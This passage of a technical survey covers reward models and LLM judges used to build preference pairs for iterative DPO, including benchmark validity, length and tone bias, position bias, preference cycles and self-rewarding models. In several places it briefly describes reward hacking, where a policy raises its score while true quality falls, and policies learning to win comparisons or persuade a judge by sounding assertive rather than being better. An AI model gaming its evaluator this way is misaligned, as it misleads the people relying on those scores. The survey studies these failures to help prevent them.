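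The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the untrained model. On the usual Elo scale, the best policy would beat the untrained model in about 55% of votes. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement, and the largest of them, with 340 billion parameters, came last. Rankings on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with these results. The best predictor was accuracy on ordinary human votes between answers from strong models, and the correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues scored each reward model by its weakest categories instead of its average.

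With only nine reward models and dozens of candidate metrics, some metric was bound to correlate well by luck, so the 0.80 is probably too high. The failure of RewardBench is easier to believe because *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports a similar result for 31 reward models. As scores on RewardBench rose from about 80 to above 90, results on seven other benchmarks did not consistently improve.

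### Reward variance, and how much of it matters for DPO

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why a reward model's accuracy can mislead. The argument concerns policy-gradient reinforcement-learning methods, such as PPO and GRPO, which raise an answer's probability according to how far its reward exceeds that of the policy's other answers. If a reward model gives all the likely answers nearly the same reward, the updates are tiny, even if it ranks them perfectly. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the rewards across the policy's answers.

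They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true quality. They also made a compressed copy of ArmoRM that ranked all answers in the same order but with smaller gaps between their scores. The policy improved more slowly with this perfectly accurate copy than with reward models that ranked only about two-thirds of the policy's answer pairs correctly. After one pass over the data, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality. Accuracy correlated negatively with that gain, partly because the set of reward models included the compressed copy.

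That experiment would come out differently in DPO. The compressed copy ranks the candidates in the same order as the original, so best-against-worst pairing produces the same pairs and the same training. Razin and colleagues also show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. Low variance in the scores is therefore harmless in DPO as long as the order is right.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, try to rebuild the argument for DPO. They replace the variance of rewards with the variance of preference probabilities:

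$$\text{PVar}_\theta[x] = \text{Var}_{y_i, y_j \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\sigma(\beta h(y_i) - \beta h(y_j))\big]$$

Here $\beta h(y)$ is the policy's implicit reward, so this quantity does not involve the external reward model. Their theorem bounds the DPO gradient on a prompt by a constant times $\text{PVar}^{1/3}$.

As stated, the theorem fails at the start of a round for pairs that a separate scorer has labelled. If the reference is a copy of the policy, every implicit reward is zero, every preference probability is one half, and the variance is zero. The bound then requires a zero gradient, but every pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.5.

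Guo and colleagues estimated the variance with an external reward model, using five answers per prompt, and ran DPO on the half of the prompts with the highest variance. Across two policies and two prompt sets, training on this half gave length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 that were 0.2 to 3.4 points higher than training on a random half, and 0.4 to 2.1 points higher than training on the half with the largest gap between best and worst answer. They give no error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

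The two criteria differ when, for example, four of five answers are equally good and the fifth is terrible. The gap is huge, but only 4 of the 10 possible comparisons are clear, so the estimated variance is about 0.10. It approaches its maximum of 0.25 when all five answers clearly differ in quality. In the first case, the pair teaches the policy to avoid one rare failure. The conclusion that still applies to DPO is that prompts seem to be worth more when the policy's candidates really differ. Widely spread scores do not in themselves make a reward model a better scorer.

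### The policy drifts away from the training data

Most public reward models were trained on answers from other language models. In an iterative loop, they have to rank answers from a single policy that changes every round. Razin and colleagues measured the effect of this mismatch by training five reward models on the same prompts and varying the share of prompts whose answers came from the policy itself. The remaining answers came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from many models.

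| Share of prompts with the policy's own answers | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | 58.7% | 61.6% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 66.0% |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | 76.2% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 63.0% |

A reward model trained entirely on other models' answers reached 76.2% accuracy on that kind of data, but was less than 9 points above chance on the policy's answers, which it would have to score. Part of the gap arises because one policy's answers resemble each other and are harder to separate. Unfamiliarity also matters, since training on the policy's answers recovered 7 points. Reward models with this pattern of accuracy were poor training signals for the policy and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the score rises while true quality falls. The training method was again a policy gradient rather than DPO, but misordered answers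 harm DPO too.

Mahan and colleagues found a larger failure in 2024. They trained several kinds of scorer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on held-out pairs from the training dataset and then on RewardBench. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on UltraInteract, one of the datasets, which covers mathematics, code and logic, was right on about 94% of held-out pairs, while the same network prompted as an LLM judge was right on 68.8%. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the judge scored 76.6% and the reward model did worse than chance, although both tests were about reasoning.

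Their proposed remedy was a generative reward model, a judge trained on preference data. It writes out its reasoning about two answers before naming the better one, and is trained with DPO to favour reasoning that led to the right verdict. This version scored 90.2% on the held-out pairs and 87.2% on RewardBench's reasoning part. The comparison favours it somewhat, since its verdicts came from a majority vote over 32 samples, while a standard reward model needs one pass per answer.

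Later results suggest that narrow training data caused more of this failure than the scalar head did. The best standard model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series is an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry network trained on 26 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. It scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, it scored 80.0%, against 59.8% for GPT-4o as a judge and 86.2% for the reasoning model o3-mini at its highest setting. Broad data makes fewer prompts unfamiliar, but a policy in its fourth round can still produce answers unlike those in the training data, and these benchmarks do not test how well the model scores such answers.

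### Refreshing the reward model between rounds

A team can retrain the reward model to keep up with the policy as it changes. After each round, the team samples pairs of answers from the new policy, has people or a strong judge label them, and trains the reward model on a mixture of old and fresh pairs before it scores the next round. In the table above, raising the share of fresh pairs from zero to half brought most of the available accuracy gain on the policy's answers, with almost no loss on other answers. Using only fresh pairs added 2 more points but lowered accuracy on other answers by almost 13.

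Labels are the main expense. UltraFeedback has about 60,000 prompts, and Razin and colleagues used 80% of its training set for their reward models, so the half-and-half mixture needs roughly 24,000 fresh comparisons. At that rate, refreshing before each of three rounds would take about 72,000. An existing reward model supplied their labels for free, but a real project can do this only if it already has a better scorer.

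Cheap preference labels may not improve a reward model enough to justify their cost. Liu and colleagues compared ways of cleaning preference data, using a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0 as the baseline. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, while those who also had written guidance for each example, search engines and help from language models raised it by 3.2. In a separate test, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points.

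Liu and colleagues also found a way to get more use out of careful labels. In each of eight iterations, they identified human-labelled pairs that the current reward model got wrong, retrieved up to eight similar pairs for each from a large pool, and had language models label the retrieved pairs with human-labelled examples in the prompt. The same approach could focus a refresh on the prompts where the policy has drifted most. But they applied it to public datasets, and it is not yet known whether it helps inside a DPO loop.

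Refreshing the reward model also changes the scale of its scores, so a higher average score in round three than in round two shows progress only if the team scores both rounds' answers with the same model.

### Length, formatting and confident tone

If annotators tend to prefer longer answers, a reward model can lower its training loss by scoring length itself. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests for this with right and wrong answers in three styles: short, longer in plain text, and longer with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In the easy condition the right answer has the richer style, in the normal condition the styles match, and in the hard condition the wrong answer has the richer style. Liu and colleagues report these accuracies:

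| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 80.4% | 71.5% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 83.9% | 73.2% | 56.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

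The first model in the table, a leading open one in 2024, picked the wrong answer 58% of the time when the wrong answer looked better. In a DPO round, each of those choices produces an inverted pair, with the wrong answer marked as preferred. A reward model can produce an inverted pair whenever the candidates include a well-formatted wrong answer, while a checker would have to reject a correct answer and accept a wrong one on the same prompt. The reward model's errors all favor answers that look better, so they add up over rounds.

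The hard condition mixes length with formatting, so Frick and colleagues test length alone with a baseline that prefers the longer answer. When one answer was right and the other wrong, this baseline picked the right one 50% of the time in mathematics and 31% of the time in code. Favouring length is therefore no better than chance in mathematics and worse than chance in code, where the failing program tends to be longer.

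A reward model's bias toward confident tone is harder to measure. The factuality part of RewardBench 2 comes closest to testing for it, because some of its wrong answers came from models instructed to make subtle factual errors, so they are fluent and plausible. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model in the table picked the accurate answer out of four 84.6% of the time, and the smallest did so 58.2% of the time. Neither benchmark varies how confident an answer sounds while keeping its facts fixed, so a reward model could do well on both and still give higher scores to answers that sound confident.

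### Repairs, and their limits

The simplest repair is to add training pairs in which the longer or better-formatted answer is the worse one, so that style stops predicting the label. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B was trained on such data. Its accuracy falls by 27 points from the easy to the hard condition, compared with 47 for the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, but it is still right on only 57% of the hard pairs. This repair also corrects only the biases developers have thought of, and a policy trained for several rounds may find others. Some teams instead leave the reward model unchanged and penalise length when they form the DPO pairs.

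ArmoRM predicts several attributes of an answer separately, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small gating network weights them according to the prompt. Developers can see which attribute raised a score and adjust for verbosity explicitly. ArmoRM's accuracy falls by about 25 points from the easy to the hard condition, less than that of many models from 2024, but its accuracy in the hard condition is no better than that of the OffsetBias model. The correctness score is also a learned prediction, so style can influence it too.

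An ensemble scores each candidate with several reward models and uses the average, the minimum or a majority vote. If three models each misorder 30% of pairs, their majority vote misorders about 22% when their errors are independent and 30% when their errors are identical. Open reward models probably share more errors than their number suggests. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. An ensemble of three also needs three forward passes per candidate.

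Better data has so far helped more than any of these designs. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 has no special loss or attribute heads, yet it loses only 10.5 points of accuracy from easy to hard pairs. Curation mattered as well as quantity. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model still misranks 13.5% of the hard pairs, which is a considerable number over several rounds, and a policy can exploit those errors.

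### Choosing a reward model now

Many published DPO recipes use ArmoRM or the first Skywork models, but better options are now available. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results with 84.1%, compared with 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro as an LLM judge and 66.5% for the similarly sized ArmoRM. The Qwen3-8B version scored about 78%, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of online DPO, lists it as its strong reward model. A team with little computing power could consider the 1.7-billion-parameter version, which scored 68.3%.

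The averages don't show the leading model's weakness on exact constraints, which matters for mixed training sets. On prompts with such constraints, like avoiding a particular letter, the model found the one compliant answer among four only 66% of the time. A few lines of code would check these constraints more accurately. In mathematics, the model scored 77.6%, compared with 89.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

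Whether to match the reward model to the policy's family is less clear. The PPO results of Malik and colleagues favour a close match, and even two models built on the same Llama base were too different. But in the DPO experiment of Frick and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter reward model from the unrelated InternLM2 family produced one of the better Llama policies, with a rating of 1204, while its 20-billion-parameter sibling gave no improvement. One round of DPO keeps the policy close to where it started, so a mismatch may do less harm than it would in longer training. The Skywork-Reward-V2 series includes reward models related to Llama and Qwen, so a team training either kind of policy can easily match families as a precaution.

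## Scoring with an LLM judge: one answer at a time or two together

A developer can change an LLM judge's scoring standard in minutes by rewriting its prompt, whereas changing a reward model's standard means collecting new training pairs. Pointwise judging (one candidate at a time) and pairwise judging (two together) introduce different errors into the DPO pairs.

In an invented example, the prompt is "Write a short condolence note to a colleague whose father has died," and the policy writes four candidates. A is brief and warm, B is longer and offers practical help, C is eloquent but formal, and D is made up of stock phrases.

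### Grading one answer at a time

1. The developers write a rubric that lists the criteria and explains each grade, say from 1 to 5.
2. The judge reads the request, the rubric and one candidate, and writes an integer grade.
3. After the judge has graded all the candidates, the pair builder sorts them by grade.

Suppose A, B and C each get a 4 and D gets a 3. D becomes the rejected answer, but the grades don't determine which of the other three should be the chosen one. Ties like this are routine. With eight candidates and five grades, at least two must share a grade. Grades also tend to bunch near the top because a capable policy seldom writes an answer that deserves a 1, and the bunching is likely to get worse as the policy improves.

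There are two common ways to break the ties. The judge can grade each candidate several times, with some randomness, and the builder averages the grades. Or the builder can read the probability that the judge gives to each possible grade and compute the expected score:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{g=1}^{G} g\,P(g \mid x,y)$$

Here $G$ is the top grade and $P(g \mid x,y)$ is the probability of the token for grade $g$, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the grades sum to 1. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, score answers this way on a scale from 1 to 7. For the four notes, the invented probabilities might be:

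| Note | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 4.15 |
| B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4.35 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 3.85 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 3.00 |

The most likely grade for A, B and C is still 4, but the expected scores separate them, so B becomes the chosen answer. Averaging sampled grades approaches the same expected scores, but much more slowly. A single sampled grade for A or B has a standard deviation of 0.57, so the judge would have to grade each note about 65 times for the 0.20 gap between them to reach twice its standard error. Token probabilities give the expected score in one pass, but only if the developers have access to them. Tripathi and colleagues left GPT models out of their experiments partly because they lacked that access.

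### Comparing two answers at a time

The judge's prompt in *Random Is Hard to Beat* is typical. It shows a request and two responses, lists five criteria (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and overall quality), and asks for the number of the better response with no explanation. A careful pairwise procedure uses such a prompt twice per pair:

1. The judge reads the two candidates and names the better one.
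2. It reads them again in the opposite order and gives a second verdict.
3. If both verdicts name the same candidate, that candidate wins. If they differ, the builder drops the pair or records a tie, worth half a win to each side.

Four candidates make six pairs and therefore twelve calls to the judge, a price that grows quickly with the number of candidates. Suppose the verdicts on the condolence notes are:

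| Pair | Winner, first order | Winner, reversed order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A | A wins |
| B and C | B | B | B wins |
| A and C | C | C | C wins |
| A and D | A | A | A wins |
| B and D | B | B | B wins |
| C and D | C | D | Tie |

The judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking can agree with all three verdicts in this cycle. The simplest way to rank the answers anyway is by win rate. A and B each have 2 wins out of 3, C has 1.5 and D has 0.5, so D is the rejected answer and A and B tie for chosen.

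The alternative is an Elo rating. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, fit the Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts and convert the result to Elo. The fit gives each candidate $i$ a strength $b_i$, choosing the strengths that make the verdicts most likely:

$$\hat b = \arg\max_b \sum_{i \neq j} W_{ij} \ln \sigma(b_i - b_j), \qquad \text{Elo}_i = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\, b_i$$

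$W_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$. For the notes, A and B have the same rating, with C 99 points below them and D 317 below. A 99-point gap means A should beat C 64% of the time, yet the judge preferred C to A in both orders.

When the judge has compared every pair of candidates equally often, this fit ranks them exactly as the win rate does, so Elo is worth the extra work only if the judge skipped some pairs. The fit also fails for a candidate that loses every comparison, because its best-fitting strength is minus infinity. Xu and colleagues use the judge's probabilities as fractional wins, which normally avoids this problem.

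A loop can also skip the ranking and train on each verdict as a DPO pair. The cycle then contributes three pairs. If the reference is a copy of the policy, all three start the round with equal weight, and their combined push on the policy is proportional to

$$[\nabla h(A) - \nabla h(B)] + [\nabla h(B) - \nabla h(C)] + [\nabla h(C) - \nabla h(A)] = 0$$

The three updates cancel if they fall in the same batch, so a cycle mostly wastes pairs and does little to push the policy in a wrong direction.

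### How often verdicts flip or run in circles

Position bias can be very large in a small judge. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang et al., 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 67.4% of the difficult answer pairs in JudgeBench correctly in one order and 42.3% in the other. The model's verdict changed with the order on 37.4% of pairs.

To see how order swapping helps, suppose the first position adds a fixed bonus to the judge's estimate of an answer's quality. The verdicts from the two orders then disagree exactly when the estimated gap in quality is smaller than the bonus. Dropping inconsistent pairs therefore removes mostly near-ties, which matter least for DPO training. A less strict option is to average the judge's probabilities over both orders. If the judge gives an answer a 95% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, averaging gives 67.5% and keeps the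 pair, while the stricter rule drops it.

Xu and colleagues had LLM judges compare three models' answers to the same instruction and counted cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, averaging over both orders of presentation. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now old. With GPT-4-Turbo, 4.0% of instructions produced a cycle when the three models differed clearly in ability, and 8.5% did when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, between 20.9% and 22.9% did, regardless of the gap in ability. Deciding each comparison by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not far from guessing. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts.

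The candidates in a DPO round all come from one policy, so the 8.5% rate for closely matched models probably applies. Eight candidates form 56 groups of three, so at that rate a prompt would have between four and five cycles on average. Tripathi and colleagues measured similar rates with newer open judges on the UltraFeedback data, 7.6% for Llama-3-70B and 10.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

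Position bias causes some of these cycles. They were more common when the judge's preferences depended more on the order of the answers. Averaging over both orders cut GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rate by 17% to 44% compared with one random order, but slightly raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's. GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on instructions where every verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's criteria shift from one comparison to the next. With the condolence notes, the judge might prefer A to B for brevity, B to C for warmth and C to A for eloquence.

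Changing the prompt doesn't help much. A structured checklist reduced cycles slightly, and letting the judge declare a tie increased both position bias and cycles. *ELSPR* (2025) also describes the gains from new prompt templates as limited, and instead tries to remove inconsistent preferences from the judge's training data.

### Confident, wordy and flattering answers

Order swapping protects only against position bias. Tripathi and colleagues tested for other biases with MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions with answers from six models. They recorded which of two answers a judge preferred. Then they had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing the facts, and asked the judge again. The table shows how often the preference flipped to the rewritten answer, averaged over the three styles.

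| Judge | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

Overall, about 35% of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9% of pointwise ones. The larger judges were no more resistant than the small ones, and the three styles worked about equally well. The pairwise verdicts already combined both orders, so a team that swaps the order can still expect this problem.

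A low flip rate doesn't by itself show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that gave every answer a 4 would never flip. A second experiment makes it less likely that the pointwise grades were stable for that reason. Tripathi and colleagues took 400 prompts, each with three format instructions that a program could check, and had judges compare a compliant answer with one that broke one, two or three of the instructions. Making the faulty answer more assertive sharply lowered pairwise accuracy when that answer broke one or two instructions. Pointwise accuracy barely changed, so the grades did reflect quality, at least on format compliance.

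The judges also evaluated pairs in which both answers followed every instruction. Pointwise judging gave the two answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. The pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although their prompt allowed ties. The prompt also included an instruction to ignore length, yet the smaller judges often favoured the wordier answer.

Like a reward model, a pairwise judge ranks one candidate above the other even when they are equally good, and tone may decide the order. In one test, a language model rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench to sound more assertive. Those models then climbed considerably in a pairwise ranking, but less in a ranking based on pointwise scores. Over several rounds, DPO could teach a policy to win comparisons by sounding assertive.

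### Accuracy with the same training data

Most comparisons of the two methods use off-the-shelf judges, but Whitehouse and colleagues trained a pointwise and a pairwise judge from the same Llama models on the same 22,000 answer pairs. They tested both on pairs of one right and one wrong answer from Frick and colleagues' benchmark. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the last two are derived from their results.

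| Judge | Clearly right | Flip or tie | Accuracy, flips and ties counted as half | Accuracy on the remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B pairwise | 61.2% | 21.9% | about 72% | 78% |
| 70B pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% | about 72% | 75% |
| 8B pairwise | 43.9% | 28.7% | about 58% | 62% |
| 8B pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | about 59% | 59% |

A pairwise judge is "clearly right" if it gives the correct verdict in both orders, and a pointwise judge is "clearly right" if it gives the right answer a strictly higher score. Whitehouse and colleagues find the pointwise judge better by this measure. But the measure counts every tie, and every verdict that flips with the order, as an error, and a pair builder can drop those pairs. On the remaining pairs, the pairwise judges are slightly more accurate, though they supply fewer pairs. The 70-billion-parameter judges show the same pattern on JudgeBench,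 but the smaller pointwise judge is about a point more accurate than its pairwise counterpart. A pointwise judge could also close some of the gap if the builder dropped pairs with small score margins.

Neither method seems more accurate in general. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, found that a language model's scores agreed with human judgments consistently more often than its pairwise preferences did. But *Reasoning over mathematical objects* cites work in which prompted judges improved substantially when they judged several answers together, particularly on tasks with no verifiable answer. Pointwise judging looks safer when style is likely to sway the judge, and pairwise judging when the differences between answers are too small to show up on a grading scale.

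### What written reasoning adds

A judge can give its verdict immediately or write its reasoning first. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a language model first explained its thoughts on two candidates. The researchers then added the explanation to the prompt and read the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" as a graded preference. Once the explanation has named a winner, though, the final token will probably repeat it with near certainty, which makes the score less useful for breaking ties. To recover a graded preference, the builder has to have the judge write several explanations and average the results.

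J1 is a method for training a judge to reason well. Its training data came from 17,000 chat prompts and 5,000 mathematics problems. For each chat prompt, a language model wrote a distorted version of the request and answered that version instead, which gave a plausible but worse answer to the original. For each mathematics problem, the worse answer had a wrong final result. Because the better answer in each pair was known, Whitehouse and colleagues could train the judge with GRPO and reward it for correct verdicts.

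They also tried a stricter rule that rewarded the judge only if it was right in both orders. This cut the 8-billion-parameter judge's share of flipped verdicts from 36.8% to 28.7% on the pairs in the table above. They trained the pointwise version on the same pairs. It scored each answer separately from 0 to 10 and received a reward when the better answer scored higher.

After training, the pairwise judge generated about 500 tokens of reasoning per comparison, and the pointwise judge generated 300 to 400 per answer. Both judges set out criteria, worked out a reference answer and tested the candidates against it. The pairwise judge also compared the candidates with each other. On the train problem from the first section, such a judge would calculate 2 hours 25 minutes and could then catch the error in C, even if the working was fluent. It does part of a checker's job without a reference answer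 from the dataset.

The results fit this account. Compared with the same 70-billion-parameter model prompted as a judge, J1 raised accuracy from 73.1% to 86.0% on mathematics and from 61.2% to 65.9% on graduate-level science questions. On pairs labelled by human votes, accuracy barely rose, from 65.9% to 66.3%. Reasoning seems to help most when there is something to work out, and may do little for the condolence notes. These comparisons combine the effects of reasoning and training, so they don't show how much reasoning contributes by itself.

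Xu and colleagues found that asking a prompted judge for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but produced more cycles. Sampling more than one explanation helps a little. A majority vote over 32 samples raised the larger J1 judge from 72.9% to 73.7% on the correctness pairs, and averaging the pointwise judge's scores over several samples reduced ties and improved accuracy. Developers can read the reasoning to see why an answer won, though a policy may learn to write answers that persuade a reasoning judge without being better.

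### Three or more answers in one prompt

A judge can also grade several answers in one prompt. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 scored four answers to each instruction together, because grades from separate runs were inconsistent. This lets the judge compare the answers and takes only one call, but each answer's grade then depends on which others are in the prompt. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama-3 judges rank three answers and then replaced one of them. The order of the other two reversed in 7.1% of cases for the 70-billion-parameter judge and 10.5% for the 8-billion-parameter one. When the replaced answer came first in the prompt, the rates were 13.5% and 17.0%.

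*Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes several ways to score answers with a judge in reinforcement learning with GRPO. A pointwise judge scores each answer alone. In the exhaustive pairwise version, the judge reads every pair in both orders and scores both answers, and an answer's reward is its average score. The pivot version picks one answer at random and compares each of the others with it, again in both orders. For eight answers, this takes 14 calls instead of 56. The listwise version extends the comparison to groups of three or more answers.

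Using a pivot would reduce the number of comparisons in DPO too, but the ranking can depend on which answer is the pivot. In the condolence-note verdicts, C comes first when A is the pivot, because it is the only note that beats A. A comes first when B is the pivot, and B comes first when C is the pivot. Xu and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they ranked 20 models by their win rates against a single baseline and tried each model as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Ranking the wrong answer first probably does more harm in DPO than in GRPO, because best-against-worst pairing uses only the top and bottom answers.

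### Pairwise judges inside a DPO loop

Guo and colleagues showed in 2024 that a pairwise judge could label the pairs for online DPO. Their policy, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, wrote only two answers per prompt, so no ranking was needed and the judge's preferences could not form a cycle. The judge, the largest PaLM 2, compared the two answers in both orders, and the one with the higher average score became the chosen answer. On requests for help, human raters preferred the online policy in 58.6% of comparisons and a policy trained with offline DPO in 20.2%. The online policy wrote longer answers, but on the summarization task raters still graded its answers higher than offline answers of the same length.

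Online training worked much better with a larger judge. In summarization comparisons evaluated by Gemini Pro, the online policy beat the offline one 82% of the time when trained with the largest judge, 47% with the middle-sized judge, and 36% with a judge the size of the policy. A weak judge's feedback on fresh answers thus produced a worse policy than the older human labels used to train the offline one.

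Guo and colleagues obtained shorter answers by editing the judge's instructions, but those answers were also less helpful. Human raters gave 4.08 out of 5 to the policy trained without a length instruction, 3.72 to the one whose judge was told to prefer "helpful and short" answers, and 3.26 to the one whose judge was told to prefer "helpful and very short" answers. The model before training scored 3.19. The policy trained with the strictest instruction kept less than a tenth of the quality gain achieved without a length instruction, so an instruction about style may reduce quality more than intended.

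A judge may also favor longer or shorter answers without being told to. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter policy to write short Chinese essays that sounded less machine-made. The policy wrote eight candidates for each of 32 prompts, and Qian formed 382 pairs of essays similar in length. A judge built on GLM-5.3-Flash read every pair in both orders and was consistent on 307 (80%). Qian turned those verdicts into DPO pairs without a ranking step.

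After a first run on 89 of the pairs, the trained policy won 18 comparisons against the starting model, lost 2 and tied 4. But after a run on 240 pairs, the median essay length fell to 75 characters, when the prompt had asked for about 300. The judge had chosen the shorter essay in 68% of the consistent pairs. It did so in both orders, so the consistency test did not filter out this bias.

Balancing the dataset so that short and long essays won equally often overall did not prevent the collapse. Qian then added a chosen-answer term to the loss, as Pang and colleagues had done for mathematics. With a weight of 0.1, the term restored part of the length and gave a win rate of 77%, counting ties as half a win. At 0.3, the improvement in style disappeared. The win rates are weak evidence of what human readers would prefer, because they rest on 24 comparisons over eight prompts and the same judge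 model supplied both the training labels and the final grades. The collapse in length is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the judge. Counting how often the chosen essay was the shorter one would have revealed the risk before training began.

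## When the judge is the policy itself or a close relative

A team can also have the policy grade its own candidates, which avoids the cost of a second model and the need for access to a stronger one. The policy may also become a better judge from round to round, unlike a fixed separate judge, because training it to follow instructions may help it follow the judging instructions. But it has all the same blind spots as a judge that it has when generating the candidates.

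### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried this with Llama 2 70B. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, each a short justification followed by a grade. A model wrote the justifications and grades, and the researchers kept those that ranked the answers as human annotators had. Each round of DPO then had four steps:

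1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts.
2. The policy writes four candidates for each prompt.
3. The policy grades every candidate three times, and the builder averages the grades.
4. The candidates with the highest and lowest averages form a pair, unless the averages are equal.

The rubric is additive, with one point for a relevant answer, another for covering a substantial part of the request, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth point is for a clear, well-organised answer written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth is for an expert answer with nothing superfluous. With this rubric, the model matched the annotators' ordering on 65.1% of answer pairs before it had seen any judging examples, compared with only 26.6% when the rubric presented five quality levels as a multiple-choice question. A figure so far below 50% probably means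 that many grades were tied and that ties counted as errors.

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| After one round of DPO | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% | 59.3% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled, but it was not adjusted for length, and the answers became 2.3 times as long. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written each one, and found the same order of improvement. Performance on mathematics improved little. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics, and proposes that the policy judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

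The evidence that the judge improves along with the policy is weak. The judging examples, which Yuan and colleagues had filtered with human rankings, accounted for most of the rise in agreement, taking it from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of DPO added 3 points on a test set of 541 examples, and some of that may be noise. The researchers also relied on other models, using one to write the prompts and Claude 2 to decide when to stop training.

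### Chosen and rejected answers converge

As the policy improves, its worst answers improve too. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama-3.1-8B and had GPT-4o mini grade the pairs. The gap between the grades of chosen and rejected answers shrank to one ninth of its original size.

They argue that this starves DPO of gradient. If $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, their theorem gives

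$$\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\| \le C\,\|z_w - z_l\|$$

where $C$ depends on the pair. The left side is the size of the bracketed term in the DPO gradient, so the update vanishes if the two representations become identical. But this is only an upper limit, and $C$ may be large, so the theorem doesn't say how much the updates shrank in practice. The self-rewarding policy's win rate also kept rising, from 11.0% after the first round to 19.7% after the fourth. Training slowed but didn't collapse. A simpler cause may explain part of the slowdown: a judge misorders more pairs when the answers are nearly equal.

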